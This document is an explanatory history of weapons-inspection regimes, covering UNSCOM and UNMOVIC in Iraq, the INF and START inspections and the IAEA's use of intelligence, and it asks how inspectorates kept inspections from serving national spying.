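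Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone as well. Military and civilian systems look alike from outside, and inspectors would need access to their inner workings to tell them apart. That access could reveal secrets about many other weapons and products. They suggest that governments agree on how they use AI rather than on what they may build, though governments would then discover a violation only after it had done damage.

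Their evidence for this forecast is thinner than their evidence about older weapons. Only five technologies in their study were both hard to distinguish and widely used. They also left out technologies that only support or improve other weapons, such as microprocessors, and much military AI does exactly that. The forecast also depends on inspectors needing to look inside the systems, and they would have less need to do so if they could check something simpler, such as the computing hardware.

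Vaynman argues in her later book that leadership changes and political unrest can also make rivals willing to risk intensive verification, according to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* (2026).

### A neutral inspectorate

Negotiators can reduce the trade-off by limiting what inspectors see, as they did in the 1987 missile treaty. Coe and Vaynman also discuss a more ambitious remedy, in which both states assign the inspections to a third party that has full access but reports only whether B is complying.

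In the model, a third-party inspectorate would remove the trade-off. It could raise τ almost to 1 while a(τ) stayed at 5.5, because A would receive a verdict and no floor plans. But A has to trust the inspectorate to report any cheating it finds, and B has to trust it to keep everything else from A. Coe and Vaynman cite UNSCOM, which the United States reportedly penetrated, as a case where the second kind of trust failed.

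Besides being infiltrated by spies, UNSCOM had itself asked foreign governments to decode its recordings of the Iraqi president's guards. Their help made its findings more credible in Washington, but it also made Iraq less likely to trust UNSCOM to keep secrets. A neutral inspectorate would need its own analysts and equipment, or some way to use a government's help without revealing its findings to that government.

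The hidden antennas would have been harder to guard against. In the model, B knows how much its openness helps A and can refuse any inspection that goes too far, but a government that suspects secret collection has to guess how much an inspection will reveal. If it assumes the worst, it may reject safe inspections by an honest inspectorate because an earlier one allowed secret collection.

UNSCOM was an unusually hard case because the Security Council had imposed it on a defeated country, and one of UNSCOM's main supporters wanted that country's government gone. Its history therefore does not prove that a neutral inspectorate must fail. Even perfect secrecy would not have been enough in Iraq. An inspectorate can certify that a country has disarmed, but Iraq also needed the Security Council to lift the sanctions, and the United States could veto that.

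## How UNMOVIC was designed to keep national intelligence services out

When the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with UNMOVIC in December 1999, it wanted inspectors to be able to use intelligence from governments without giving those governments Iraq's secrets in return. Celso Amorim's panel had outlined such a body that March, and UNMOVIC's first chairman, Hans Blix, worked out the details a year later. Blix was a Swedish diplomat who had run the IAEA from 1981 to 1997.

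Neither the panel nor Blix investigated the spying. In an interview on 12 June 2000, published in Arms Control Today as *Anticipating Inspections*, Blix said he was "not exactly sure what UNSCOM did" and was following the pattern he had set at the IAEA. So he based his safeguards on his own experience and newspaper allegations, without an official account of what had gone wrong.

### The panel's advice and the Council's order

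The panel finished on 27 March 1999, less than four weeks after The Washington Post reported on the hidden antennas. Its 20 members included Duelfer, who, according to Ritter, had told him to stop looking into suspected American intelligence collection. In *Letter dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the Panels*, Amorim (1999) sent the Council the panel's report, which does not discuss the allegations, though some of its advice matches them closely.

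The panel advised that governments should give the inspectors intelligence but receive none in return, and that the monitoring system should serve only the purposes the Council had set. It wanted specifications for all monitoring equipment, down to the power units, and qualified people to maintain it. It also wanted the inspectorate to buy new technology independently. Under these rules, UNSCOM would have had to check the work of the American technicians who installed and serviced its radio relays.

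The panel recommended that anyone appointed for a year or more be an international civil servant, that the UN limit its use of experts paid by their governments, and that every employee sign an enforceable agreement.

Paragraph 6 of Resolution 1284 made the advice on staff mandatory. It gave the new chairman 45 days to submit an organizational plan, using the panel's recommendations "as appropriate". He had to recruit from as many countries as possible and provide technical and cultural training. His staff would come under Article 100 of the UN Charter, which forbids UN officials to take instructions from governments. The paragraph did not mention intelligence, so the one-way rule entered UNMOVIC's design through the panel's report and Blix's plan.

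Blix took office on 1 March 2000. His plan went to the Council on 6 April, and the Council approved it a week later.

### Who employed the inspectors

UNSCOM had relied mainly on staff lent and paid by governments. UNMOVIC's *Organizational plan for the United Nations Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission* (2000) made most of its staff UN employees. An officer like "Moe Dobbs", who took instructions from Ekéus while still employed by the CIA, would now have had to leave the agency or hide that he worked there.

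UNMOVIC could not permanently employ every specialist it needed, so Blix kept rosters. Specialists took UNMOVIC's own training course before joining a roster and received a UN contract when a team needed them. Governments could still nominate people, but often had to do so long before anyone had planned the inspection. This made it harder for a government to assemble a group of intelligence officers for a particular inspection, as Ritter says the CIA did in June 1996.

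UNMOVIC could use experts paid by their governments only in special circumstances and with Blix's express approval. UNSCOM had depended on such experts partly because it started without a budget. A small share of Iraq's oil revenue funded UNMOVIC from the beginning, according to its *Basic facts* (2002).

UNMOVIC recruited from many countries in response to Aziz's complaint that Americans dominated UNSCOM. Blix warned that some regions, notably Africa, had few weapons specialists. Even so, UNMOVIC's *Twelfth quarterly report of the Executive Chairman* (2003) counted 202 staff in Iraq, including 84 inspectors, from 60 countries. Such a mixed staff would make it harder for one government to take over an operation, as the United States did with the radio interception in 1998. But any of the 202 could still have spied for their own country, and recruiting from more countries gives more governments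 the chance to try.

### How intelligence came in

Blix had the impression that UNSCOM had let intelligence in at many points, with different groups handling it. He let it into UNMOVIC only through himself and the official in charge of a new Office for Outside Information. In June 2000 he said he did not want any intelligence until he had hired a professional to run the office.

The official had to examine each report critically and, ideally, compare it with others. Blix told reporters on his first day that a lot of disinformation was circulating, according to *Blix Takes Over UN Weapons Inspectors for Iraq* (Aita, 2000). A biological or chemical specialist could help judge whether a report was plausible. If inspectors wanted to act on a report, UNMOVIC first asked the government that had supplied it whether doing so would endanger the source. Blix then decided who else on the staff needed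 to see it.

The commission placed similar need-to-know limits on its central database and on information about where and when inspections would take place. These limits kept Iraq from learning where inspectors would go next and restricted how much any one employee could tell their home government.

Need-to-know rules can also hinder an inspectorate. In 1998 the United States let only Butler and Duelfer see the radio intercepts, not the investigators who could have used them. Blix gave suppliers a similar power by requiring their consent before he passed their information on, which he considered necessary to keep their confidence. But he insisted that he and his intelligence official be able to see everything. His plan also dropped the permanent post of deputy chairman, which Duelfer had held.

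UNMOVIC's plan requires the flow of intelligence to be "one-way only" and limits it to matters within the commission's mandate. Rice (2000), in *UN Security Council Approves UNMOVIC Plan*, linked this rule directly to the allegations of January 1999. The rule ended the kind of exchange in which Ritter took U-2 film to Israel and discussed the Iraqi president's guards with three governments. Blix said it was not UNMOVIC's business to find out where Saddam Hussein was or where Iraq kept its anti-aircraft artillery.

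As an exception to the rule, UNMOVIC could talk to intelligence suppliers to clarify a report or to tell them what interested it. An inspectorate could hardly get useful intelligence without such talks, but its questions can give information away, as UNSCOM's requests for U-2 photographs had.

### The College of Commissioners and the equipment

Blix chaired a College of Commissioners with 16 other members, which met at least every three months. UNSCOM's commissioners had been mostly technical experts. The College added career diplomats and let a wider group question the chairman's decisions. Under Butler, most of the Council had known little about the radio interception.

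The College was weaker than the body the panel had suggested, which might have heard Iraqi complaints about inspections and been chaired by a diplomat from a non-permanent member of the Council. In Blix's plan, the College advised him on policy and on his reports to the Council, and he made the final decisions. It was also not wholly independent of governments. Rice's *Blix Assumes Charge of UNMOVIC; Security Council Debates Oil-for-Food* lists among its members an American assistant secretary of state, officials from the Russian and Chinese foreign ministries, and the director of arms control at the British defence ministry.

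The College would have struggled to enforce the one-way rule because the intelligence official shared sensitive material only with Blix and people he named. Most commissioners would not have known what governments were sending or asking for.

The plan made one of UNMOVIC's own divisions responsible for installing and maintaining its equipment. This addressed the report of the hidden antennas, whether or not Blix intended it to. But the division could still obtain the equipment with governments' help.

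### The inspections of 2002–2003

Iraq rejected UNMOVIC at first. Aziz said the Council's approval of the plan "does not mean anything to us", according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *More Preparations Without Progress for UNMOVIC* (2000). Iraq accepted inspections only in September 2002, when the United States was threatening to invade. Inspectors returned on 27 November and worked until 17 March 2003, two days before the war began.

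In those 16 weeks UNMOVIC carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites, 88 of which nobody had inspected before. The IAEA carried out another 237 at 148 sites, according to Arms Control Today's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003*. Iraq gave inspectors access to palaces, private houses and military camps, almost always promptly. By the end of February UNMOVIC had seen no convincing evidence that Iraqi officials knew in advance where teams were going.

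This is good evidence that UNMOVIC kept its plans secret from Iraq, but little evidence about whether Iraq trusted the new safeguards. Blix told the Council that the easier access "may well be due to the strong outside pressure" (*Oral introduction of the 12th quarterly report of UNMOVIC*, Blix, 2003).

About a dozen countries supplied intelligence, and UNMOVIC used much of it. The best result came in January 2003, when a tip led inspectors to a private home containing documents, mostly about enriching uranium with lasers. The White House identified the owner as an Iraqi scientist, Faleh Hassan. Other tips led to sites with no banned items, though some held conventional munitions. *Briefing of the Security Council, 14 February 2003* (Blix, 2003) describes even these visits as useful because they showed that Iraq was moving conventional weapons around and that suspicious movements did not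 necessarily involve banned ones.

Intelligence agencies also reported that Iraq was making biological weapons in trucks. Inspectors searched for the trucks and found mobile food-testing laboratories, mobile workshops and containers of seed-processing equipment. They used ground-penetrating radar to search for underground weapons plants and found none.

The rule that UNMOVIC should examine intelligence critically was tested most publicly on 5 February 2003, when US Secretary of State Colin Powell presented American evidence to the Council. Powell's analysts had identified trucks at a munitions depot as chemical decontamination vehicles, and suggested that Iraq had cleaned up the site before an inspection. Nine days later Blix pointed out that Iraq had declared the depot and would have expected a visit. He added that the two satellite pictures were taken several weeks apart, so the movement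 of munitions "could just as easily have been a routine activity". An inspectorate that depended on American analysts would have found it harder to question their conclusions in front of the American delegation.

After the war, Blix told the Security Council that UNMOVIC had never found evidence that Iraq had continued or resumed its banned programmes, apart from the Al Samoud 2, a missile that exceeded the permitted range. He added that this did not prove there was nothing to find (*Notes for the briefing of the Security Council*, Blix, 2003).

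### The U-2 again

Blix brought back the U-2 under arrangements similar to UNSCOM's. Iraq refused to guarantee the plane's safety unless UNMOVIC met conditions that went beyond what UNSCOM had accepted. Iraq agreed to the flights on 10 February 2003, and the first took place a week later.

The Congressional Research Service (2003) reported that Iraq had initially objected to French and Russian aircraft too. This weakens the argument that fear of American spying explained Iraq's objection, especially because Iraqi officials had suggested Russian and French-built aircraft in 1993. But by 2003 Iraq was facing an invasion and had reason to worry about anyone who photographed its army.

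The United States flew the U-2 for UNMOVIC and France flew a Mirage, and together they had made 16 flights by mid-March. Both planes could send digital pictures to New York within a few hours, whereas in the early 1990s UNSCOM waited while American analysts studied the film. The French plane also gave UNMOVIC a source of pictures other than the United States, and Russia and Germany had offered aircraft as well.

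The one-way rule worked for a defector's report, but it could not work the same way for these flights, because UNMOVIC had to tell the Americans where to fly. If American officials kept copies of the pictures, they could study them for any purpose, including the coming invasion. UNMOVIC had become less dependent on one government's cameras, but the governments that operated the cameras could still see what interested UNMOVIC.

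### The charge returns

Soon after the inspections resumed, an official Iraqi newspaper warned inspectors not to become "a spying eye for America and Britain" (Minnesota Daily, *Hussein Decries U.S. but Says He Welcomes U.N. Inspections*). In an Army Day speech on 6 January 2003, Saddam Hussein himself said the inspectors were compiling lists of scientists, asking workers questions with hidden purposes, and gathering information about army camps and permitted military production. He called most or all of this "pure intelligence work" (RFE/RL, 2003). According to CNN's *Hussein Calls U.N. Weapons Inspectors Spies* (2003), he accused them of preparing the way for an American attack.

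Hiro Ueki, a spokesman for the inspectors, said they were doing their job objectively. According to Fox News, the IAEA's spokeswoman denied that its inspectors worked for any government or gave information directly to any single one. Blix answered three weeks later in *The Security Council, 27 January 2003* (Blix, 2003) that he "might not defend every question" his inspectors had asked, but that Iraq knew the questions did not serve intelligence purposes.

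Saddam's examples were all things inspectors did openly. The Council had authorised UNMOVIC to ask for the names of people who had worked on banned weapons, and Amorim's panel had recommended regular inspections of military sites. Iraqi officials also readily mistook innocent behaviour for spying. When five inspectors went sightseeing at a mosque, took off their shoes and chatted with their hosts, the authorities protested that this was an unannounced inspection.

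His complaint about the army camps had more substance. Blix had noted in 2000 that the IAEA's agreements with states require it to keep their information confidential, while UNMOVIC had no such agreement with Iraq and reported to Council members. One of those members was now massing troops on Iraq's border. Even a correct report to the Council could have given that government useful information about an Iraqi base if it was detailed enough.

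### Lost experts and reluctant suppliers

Critics worried that UNMOVIC would lose its best people under the new staffing rules. About two thirds of UNSCOM's professional staff had left by April 2000, and the rest had to compete with outsiders for UN posts. Some governments wanted UNMOVIC to hire nobody from UNSCOM. The Russian foreign ministry complained that Blix's plan overrated the experience of a staff that had "compromised itself".

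Blix wanted both new people and what he called institutional memory. UNSCOM's staff had started leaving when its work in Iraq collapsed, so most of the departures were not his doing. He kept some of those who remained, inherited the archives, and had trained 380 people by February 2003. UNMOVIC still turned to governments for help with hard technical questions. It brought experts from China, France, Germany, Britain, Ukraine and the United States to New York for two days to judge the range of Iraq's missiles. This was a safer way to borrow expertise than UNSCOM's, because the experts assessed data at headquarters and did not enter Iraqi sites.

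A second worry was that governments would not share intelligence if they got nothing for it. Israel had helped UNSCOM partly in return for American pictures of Iraq, and UNMOVIC could not offer that kind of trade. Amorim's panel expected that governments would share more if they trusted the inspectorate to protect their secrets, and Blix said this approach had worked at the IAEA.

The results only partly support him. The amount of intelligence gradually increased, but at the end of February 2003 UNMOVIC was still asking for more. A week later Blix said he would rather have twice as much good information about sites than twice as many inspectors. We can't tell whether governments were holding back their best material or had none. The tips that inspectors followed up mostly led nowhere, which suggests that the intelligence was poor.

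After the invasion, the United States needed UNMOVIC less and shared very little information with it. UNMOVIC (2003) reported that it and the IAEA had received only the public statement about the Iraq Survey Group's interim report, not the report itself.

### What anyone could check

Blix said that if he found people on his staff working for other agencies, "I will throw them out," but his plan did not describe how to find them. A UN contract also could not prevent an inspector from talking to intelligence officers at home after a mission. Butler had assumed that UNSCOM's experts did this. UNMOVIC's roster system may even have made it easier, because specialists could return to jobs in their own countries between missions.

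The table separates what someone outside UNMOVIC could have checked from what they had to take on trust.

| Safeguard | What an outsider could check | What rested on trust |
|---|---|---|
| UN pay and contracts | Payroll records and the exceptions UNMOVIC published | That nobody had a second, secret employer |
| Trained rosters | Who had taken the courses, and from which countries | A government's reasons for suggesting a name |
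| Limits on experts paid by governments | How many there were and whether Blix had approved them | What they told their governments |
| Wide recruitment | Staff numbers by country | That colleagues would notice and report a spy |
| Need-to-know handling | Whether Iraq seemed to expect an inspection | That staff kept what they knew from their own governments |
| College of Commissioners | Its membership and the general subjects of its closed meetings | That Blix told it what it needed to know |
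| One-way rule | Almost nothing | Blix and the official who dealt with the suppliers |
| UNMOVIC's control of its equipment | The equipment, if independent engineers opened it | That suppliers had added nothing to it |

Outsiders could check only the safeguards on who the inspectors were, but the spying charge had been about where information went. An Iraqi official could count the American inspectors in Baghdad but could not sit in on a meeting between UNMOVIC and the CIA. Even if everyone at that meeting followed the rules, a government could still try to bug Blix, as later reports said had happened.

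The published exceptions also show why checking who pays the staff isn't enough. In February 2003, everyone UNMOVIC employed at its Baghdad centre was on the UN's staff except aircrews and people supplied by two governments. Switzerland supplied workers to refurbish the offices, and New Zealand supplied medical and communications staff. New Zealand shares signals intelligence with the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. There is no evidence that its staff did anything wrong, but a service that wanted to listen in on the inspectors would have wanted someone in a communications job.

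The safeguard against rigged equipment was hardly tested. UNMOVIC's inspectors carried secure radios and satellite phones, but at the end of February, less than three weeks before they left Iraq, its surveillance cameras were still in Cyprus, waiting to be shipped to Baghdad.

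## Why American and Soviet inspectors could collect intelligence without breaking their treaties

Under the arms treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union, each side's inspectors were openly its own officials, and their job was to report to their government. The treaties had no rule against this, whereas UNMOVIC tried to stop its inspectors from passing what they learned to their own governments.

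The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed on 8 December 1987, is the best example. It eliminated all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, about 2,700 missiles. Its inspection protocol, which the Federation of American Scientists has published, forbade inspectors to disclose what they learned "except with the express permission of the inspecting Party", meaning the inspector's own government. An American officer could therefore tell the CIA everything he had seen at a Soviet missile base without breaking the treaty.

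Both sides had long expected inspectors to behave this way. In a 1951 study that Coe and Vaynman quote, the CIA predicted that each side would pick up "collateral" information about the other's economy, training and equipment. It expected the United States to gain more than the Soviet Union, which was the more closed society. Soviet negotiators thought so too, and for most of the Cold War they rejected mandatory inspections as espionage.

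### Soviet inspectors in American factories

In the first round of INF talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections, with nearly unrestricted access to any site connected with missiles. Coe and Vaynman found that American officials sometimes proposed inspections they would not have accepted themselves, because they were confident that the Soviets would refuse and look bad.

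Then Soviet leaders changed their minds. At a Politburo meeting in August 1986 about conventional forces, Gorbachev's adviser Oleg Grinevsky argued that inspections would also let the Soviet Union learn about American forces. The chief of the General Staff, Sergei Akhromeyev, objected that the Americans would "see all that shame", meaning the disorganised state of Soviet divisions in Europe. The politicians outvoted him. By 1987 the head of the Soviet INF delegation, Yuli Vorontsov, was boasting that his side wanted inspectors inside the missile factories while the Americans would send them only to the gates. Some of the Soviet offers were probably bluffs too.

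The US government now had to consider Soviet inspectors in American plants, where they might learn about stealth aircraft, radar and manufacturing methods. The CIA recommended having no on-site inspections. Officials began to call the proposal for "anytime, anywhere" inspections the "Fruit Loops" proposal, because it would have let a Soviet team demand to see the factory that made the breakfast cereal. William Burns, who ran the US arms control agency, told Congress in 1988 that such inspections unnecessarily put American security at risk.

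The final treaty limited inspections to listed sites, 130 of them Soviet and 31 American, including bases in Western Europe. Each side could also watch the gates of one factory. At most sites, inspectors could look only inside buildings, vehicles and containers big enough to hold a banned missile or its equipment, which ruled out filing cabinets, for example.

### Soldiers and attachés as inspectors

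In January 1988, Reagan ordered the Defense Department to create the On-Site Inspection Agency within the department. The agency's official history, *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* (Harahan 1993), describes its first director, Brigadier General Roland Lajoie, as a Soviet specialist who had been the US Army attaché in Moscow. Lajoie had also commanded the US Military Liaison Mission, whose officers had the right to travel around East Germany and observe Soviet forces there.

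Scott Ritter joined the agency as a junior Marine officer, before he worked at UNSCOM. In Truthdig's *Arms Control, With a Heart*, he wrote that the liaison mission's real but unstated job was to spy. A Soviet sentry shot and killed one of its officers, Arthur Nicholson, in 1985. Krepon's *The Waning of On-Site Inspections and Strategic Seychel* describes people who had served in the mission or as attachés as prime recruits for the new agency. Most of the agency's staff were members of the armed forces, which continued to train and pay them, according to a US law reproduced by GovInfo. UNMOVIC's rules would have excluded nearly all of these people unless they resigned.

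Two former directors of the agency wrote in Defense One's *Don't Let On-Site Inspections Go Extinct* (2020) that its teams were "fully supported by national intelligence resources". They gave this support, which would have been a scandal at UNSCOM, as a reason the inspections had worked.

### What the host controlled

The treaty could not stop an inspector from looking around, so it limited who came, where they went and what they carried.

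Each government sent the other lists of up to 200 proposed inspectors, who had to be its own citizens. The other side had 20 days to review the names and could reject them. It could later have an inspector removed for breaking the inspection rules, or if it discovered that it had once expelled that person.

Escorts met each team at the airport and stayed with it until it left. They decided how the inspectors travelled and had up to nine hours to bring them to the site the inspectors had named, which gave the site's staff some time to prepare. In some inspections the host could keep other equipment covered if it showed that the object was not a banned missile. It could do this by lifting part of the cover, or by measuring or weighing the object. The two former directors credit these early forms of managed access with protecting real secrets while still showing compliance.

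The escorts also examined the team's equipment at the airport while the inspectors watched. They impounded anything that could do more than the inspections required. Equipment that stayed in the country between visits went into a store that neither side could open alone. At missile bases, only the escorts could take photographs. They did so at the inspectors' request, using the inspectors' instant camera, and each side kept a print.

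These checks would have made it much harder to hide an antenna in a radio relay, as American technicians reportedly did at UNSCOM, because Soviet officials could have examined the relay before anyone installed it. But the checks couldn't stop inspectors from remembering what they saw, and the treaty protected their notes by giving their papers the same immunity as a diplomat's.

Hosts practised for the visits. *A Brief History of the On-Site Inspection Agency* describes mock inspections, held in the United States and Europe before the treaty took effect, that helped the agency prepare to escort the Soviets. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Holds a Dry Run for Soviet Inspection of Missile Facilities* reported one exercise in which Pentagon officials rushed American and Soviet journalists from an airport near Washington to Redstone Arsenal. The European countries where American missiles were based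 asked the agency how intrusive the Soviet inspectors would be.

The agency also worried about its own people. The director of the FBI, which handled counterintelligence against Soviet inspectors in the United States, chose Edward Curran as the agency's deputy director for counterintelligence. Curran assigned Ritter to protect the Americans who would live for months beside a Soviet missile factory. By Ritter's account, he wrote a plan for random lie-detector tests and three counterintelligence officers. Colonel Douglas Englund, who was to lead the inspectors there, thought the plan was lunacy and would do more harm than good. Lajoie kept the three posts, but he quietly ended the lie-detector tests after taking one himself.

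### The X-ray machine at Votkinsk

The factory was at Votkinsk, about 700 miles east of Moscow, in a region closed to foreigners. It had assembled the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and still made the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed. The first stages of the two missiles looked alike. In return, Soviet inspectors watched a plant at Magna, Utah, that had made rocket motors for the American Pershing II.

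Each side could keep up to 30 inspectors at the other's factory. They stayed outside the walls, patrolled the perimeter and checked any vehicle large enough to carry a missile. The Los Angeles Times (1989) reported 28 American television cameras at Votkinsk and four Soviet ones at Magna. The Americans measured trucks and railcars with an infrared scanner, while the Soviets used a long pole with black and white stripes.

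Soviet officials kept the Americans close to the plant. Phyllis Sanders, a nurse who worked there from 1991, recalled that the 30 inspectors lived on about two and a half acres. They had to ask a day in advance to leave, were often refused, and always had an escort.

The Americans designed an X-ray system called CargoScan to distinguish the two missiles without opening every canister. It measured the length and diameter of the second stage, where the missiles differed, and was meant to show nothing more about the SS-25. Soviet engineers laid the foundations for the building that housed it. In December 1989, diplomats agreed on the rules for using the system, and the Americans declared it ready in January 1990.

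Soviet officials objected in late February 1990 because they were concerned about how the Americans would store the magnetic tapes, how the two sides would operate the machine together, and whether the X-rays were safe, according to Harahan. Coe and Vaynman also mention a complaint that the images were several centimetres larger than the two sides had agreed.

On 1 March a railcar carrying a missile came out of the plant, and Soviet officials refused to let the Americans scan it. The railcar stood in a building in the American compound, under constant watch, until 9 March. Then the plant's officials took it away and sent out two more missiles without scans. The US Secretary of State, James Baker, protested to the Soviet foreign minister.

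When the American commander asked to look inside the first canister, Soviet officials opened it, and his inspectors checked the other two railcars by hand. So although a government smuggling out banned missiles might also have objected to the machine, the Soviets seem to have objected less to the check than to the machine and its records. Analysts can study a recorded image for much longer than an inspector can look into a canister, even for years, and a few extra centimetres might show them something about the SS-25.

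The Americans were also partly to blame. Ritter wrote that they had declared the machine operational on their own authority, after being late with the technical documents the treaty required. They were under pressure from Senator Jesse Helms, who was using the delays to attack the treaty. The Soviets even sent a bill for the missiles' late departure.

Soviet officials suspected that the CargoScan sensor was collecting too much, and they stopped it. American and Soviet experts then spent five days at Votkinsk and agreed on changes to the equipment and the procedures. CargoScan was working by the end of March, within weeks of being stopped, and neither country left the treaty.

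### START, New START and the end of inspections

The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991 extended inspections to long-range nuclear weapons and set more detailed rules. Inspectors could use their visas only for treaty work, and a government could object to an inspector only on specified grounds. The U.S. State Department's *START Treaty Annex 8 to the Inspection Protocol* lists the equipment that an American team could bring, including five 30-metre measuring tapes and ten 3-metre ones.

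New START, signed in 2010, allowed each side up to 18 short-notice inspections a year, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Inspection Regime is the Key to New Start*. Inspectors could count the warheads on deployed missiles, which the two former agency directors say is impossible without on-site visits.

The two countries agreed to stop the visits during the COVID-19 pandemic, and the visits never resumed. When the United States tried to restart them in 2022, Russia refused, arguing that the Americans were demanding access to Russian sites while denying Russian inspectors access to American ones (Ritter 2022). In February 2023 Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty, citing American support for Ukraine and other hostile acts by the West, according to NTI, though Russia said it would still keep to the limits on weapons. The war probably mattered more than the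 access dispute, but Russia's first complaint was about lost reciprocity, not spying by the inspectors.

New START expired on 5 February 2026, and no treaty now gives American and Russian inspectors the right to visit each other's nuclear bases. President Trump wrote that day that he wanted a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty" instead of an extension, but no negotiations were under way, according to the Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026). On 19 November Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their declaration, printed in Xinhua's *Full text* (2026), does not mention inspections, and Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reported that they set no timetable.

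### What was missing in Iraq

UNSCOM's early staff included some of the same people. Englund became its director of operations, and Tom Brock, who had led an INF inspection team, was his main operations officer. Ritter says they modelled UNSCOM's inspections on the INF ones, and that the CIA called the three of them "the INF Mafia". They could copy the way INF teams checked declarations, but UNSCOM lacked the conditions that had made Soviet and American spying tolerable.

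The most important reason was reciprocity. While Americans watched Votkinsk, Soviet inspectors watched Magna, Utah, so each government gained something from the exchange and could retaliate if the other abused it. Iraq had no inspectors in the United States, so it could retaliate only by obstructing UNSCOM, which brought threats from the Security Council.

Iraq also had much less control than the Soviet Union over inspectors' movements and equipment. Soviet escorts decided how a team travelled, and would have been entitled to impound radio scanners like UNSCOM's at the airport.

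UNSCOM claimed to be neutral, but according to Ritter, American intelligence officials held that Englund and Brock were still serving officers who answered to Washington. The Americans and Soviets had agreed to this arrangement at Votkinsk, but in UNSCOM's case it broke its promise of neutrality to Iraq.

Even with all these conditions, Iraq might have found the inspections too dangerous. Soviet leaders had concluded that American inspectors would embarrass their generals without changing the balance of power. Saddam Hussein had reason to fear for his own safety, because the inspectors in Iraq studied his bodyguards.

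Inspectors following the INF rules would also have failed to find what Iraq was hiding, because those rules suited large missiles at declared sites. Nine hours' notice would have given Iraqi crews plenty of time to load their trucks, and a rule against opening small containers would have kept inspectors out of the boxes of weapons documents in the chicken house at Haidar.

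## Intelligence given to the IAEA and the charges made by North Korea and Iran

The IAEA employs its own inspectors, and Blix took it as his model for UNMOVIC. But it also uses intelligence that governments choose to give it. North Korea complained in 1993 that using this intelligence made the inspections serve American spies. Iran has made a similar complaint and also accused the agency of passing Iranian secrets to the countries that bombed Iran's nuclear sites.

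### How a tip reaches the agency

Before the Gulf War, IAEA inspectors mainly checked that nuclear material was where a state had declared it to be. While they did this in Iraq, the country ran a large weapons programme out of their sight. *Intel Inside* (Hibbs 2012) describes how the agency then began searching for hidden work and relying more on information from outsiders, which it calls third-party information. Most of this information is public, but some comes from intelligence services.

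Like UNSCOM, the IAEA needs intelligence to know where to look. Acton (2014) points out in *International Verification and Intelligence* that inspectors can check a tip on site because states regard them as legitimate. The agency's main sources are still states' declarations and its own work, according to *ESARDA contributions to IAEA's State Level Concept*.

Jenkins's *IAEA Intelligence Acquisition Practices* quotes Tariq Rauf and Robert Kelley, who both worked at the IAEA while it was investigating Iran, on how the agency receives intelligence. They say a government usually gives documents or computer files to an assistant in the Director General's office or to the head of the safeguards department, which runs the inspections. It may instead hold a closed briefing at its embassy.

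A government that gives the IAEA a photograph may have degraded it to protect its source, which makes the photograph harder to authenticate. The agency's analysts compare what they receive with the inspected state's declarations, inspection results, satellite pictures and other governments' information. In early 2003 they examined letters that seemed to show Iraq buying uranium from Niger. They compared these with genuine letters from Niger's government, and the agency told the Security Council that the letters about the uranium were not authentic.

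If the material passes such checks, the Director General decides whether to confront the state. He normally asks for an explanation first, and then for access to a place or a person. If the answers are inadequate, he can request a special inspection, which may go beyond the sites the state has declared. If the state refuses, the agency's 35-nation Board of Governors can report it to the Security Council.

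Rauf and Kelley found no established process for showing the intelligence to the accused state or to the Board. They also insisted that the agency must not tell intelligence services whether their tips were correct. Like UNMOVIC's one-way rule, this is hard to follow completely, because even a request to visit a site reveals some information.

### North Korea, 1992–1993

In May 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single run in 1990. IAEA inspectors wiped surfaces at the Yongbyon reprocessing plant to collect tiny particles. Plutonium decays into americium at a known rate, so the ratio of the two in a particle shows when the plutonium was separated. The samples suggested several runs. The waste did not match the declared plutonium either, so North Korea had probably made more than it admitted.

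American satellite photographs showed two places to look for proof. Both sites were near the plant and appeared to hold nuclear waste, and there were signs that North Korean crews had tried to disguise them. On 9 February 1993 Blix, then the IAEA's Director General, requested a special inspection of both. North Korea refused, saying they were military sites unconnected to nuclear work. The Board looked at the photographs in a closed session later that month and gave North Korea a month to comply. On 12 March North Korea announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

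North Korea's government said that accepting the inspection would legitimise American espionage and start to expose all its military installations. It had some reason to worry, because it was still formally at war with the United States and could not know which base the next photograph would show. But the IAEA had used the photographs only to decide where to inspect. The agency's suspicion rested on samples its own inspectors had taken, which the complaint about espionage did not explain.

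The Board reported North Korea to the Security Council on 1 April. After talks with the United States, North Korea suspended its withdrawal. A 1994 agreement postponed the inspection for years, and it never took place. North Korea left the treaty in 2003, tested a nuclear weapon in 2006 and expelled the last IAEA inspectors in 2009.

### Why governments keep evidence to themselves

When the United States showed its photographs to the Board, it also showed other governments what its satellites could see. The political scientists Carnegie and Carson call this a disclosure dilemma in *Secrets in Global Governance*. Exposing a violation brings "incrimination benefits", because other states may help to stop it. It also brings "adaptation costs", because the violator learns how it was detected and changes its behaviour. In 1978 American officials had clear signs that Pakistan had misled them about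 a secret nuclear weapons programme. They knew that publicity would help other countries act against the programme, but they kept quiet.

A government that publishes its conclusion without the sensitive details seldom persuades others, because they need those details to check the claim and the government usually has a stake in the outcome. Sharing the details only with close allies isn't enough either. The United States might trust Britain and Australia with raw intelligence, but it might also need the votes of Ghana and Estonia to get a decision from the IAEA's Board.

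Carnegie and Carson's solution is an international body that keeps the details of the intelligence it receives secret, has its own experts test them, and publishes only the experts' conclusions. To be believed, the body needs a reputation for unbiased technical judgement as well as good security.

Governments may share intelligence with an inspectorate even if it can't protect secrets perfectly. Suppose, for illustration, that a government puts the harm from losing a source at 10 and the benefit of getting a violator investigated at 3. It won't publish what it knows if that would certainly expose the source, but it will tell an inspectorate if it thinks the chance of a leak is below 30%. One official told Carnegie and Carson that member states expected a few governments to hack into some of his organisation's systems, but still found the systems useful because they kept everyone else out.

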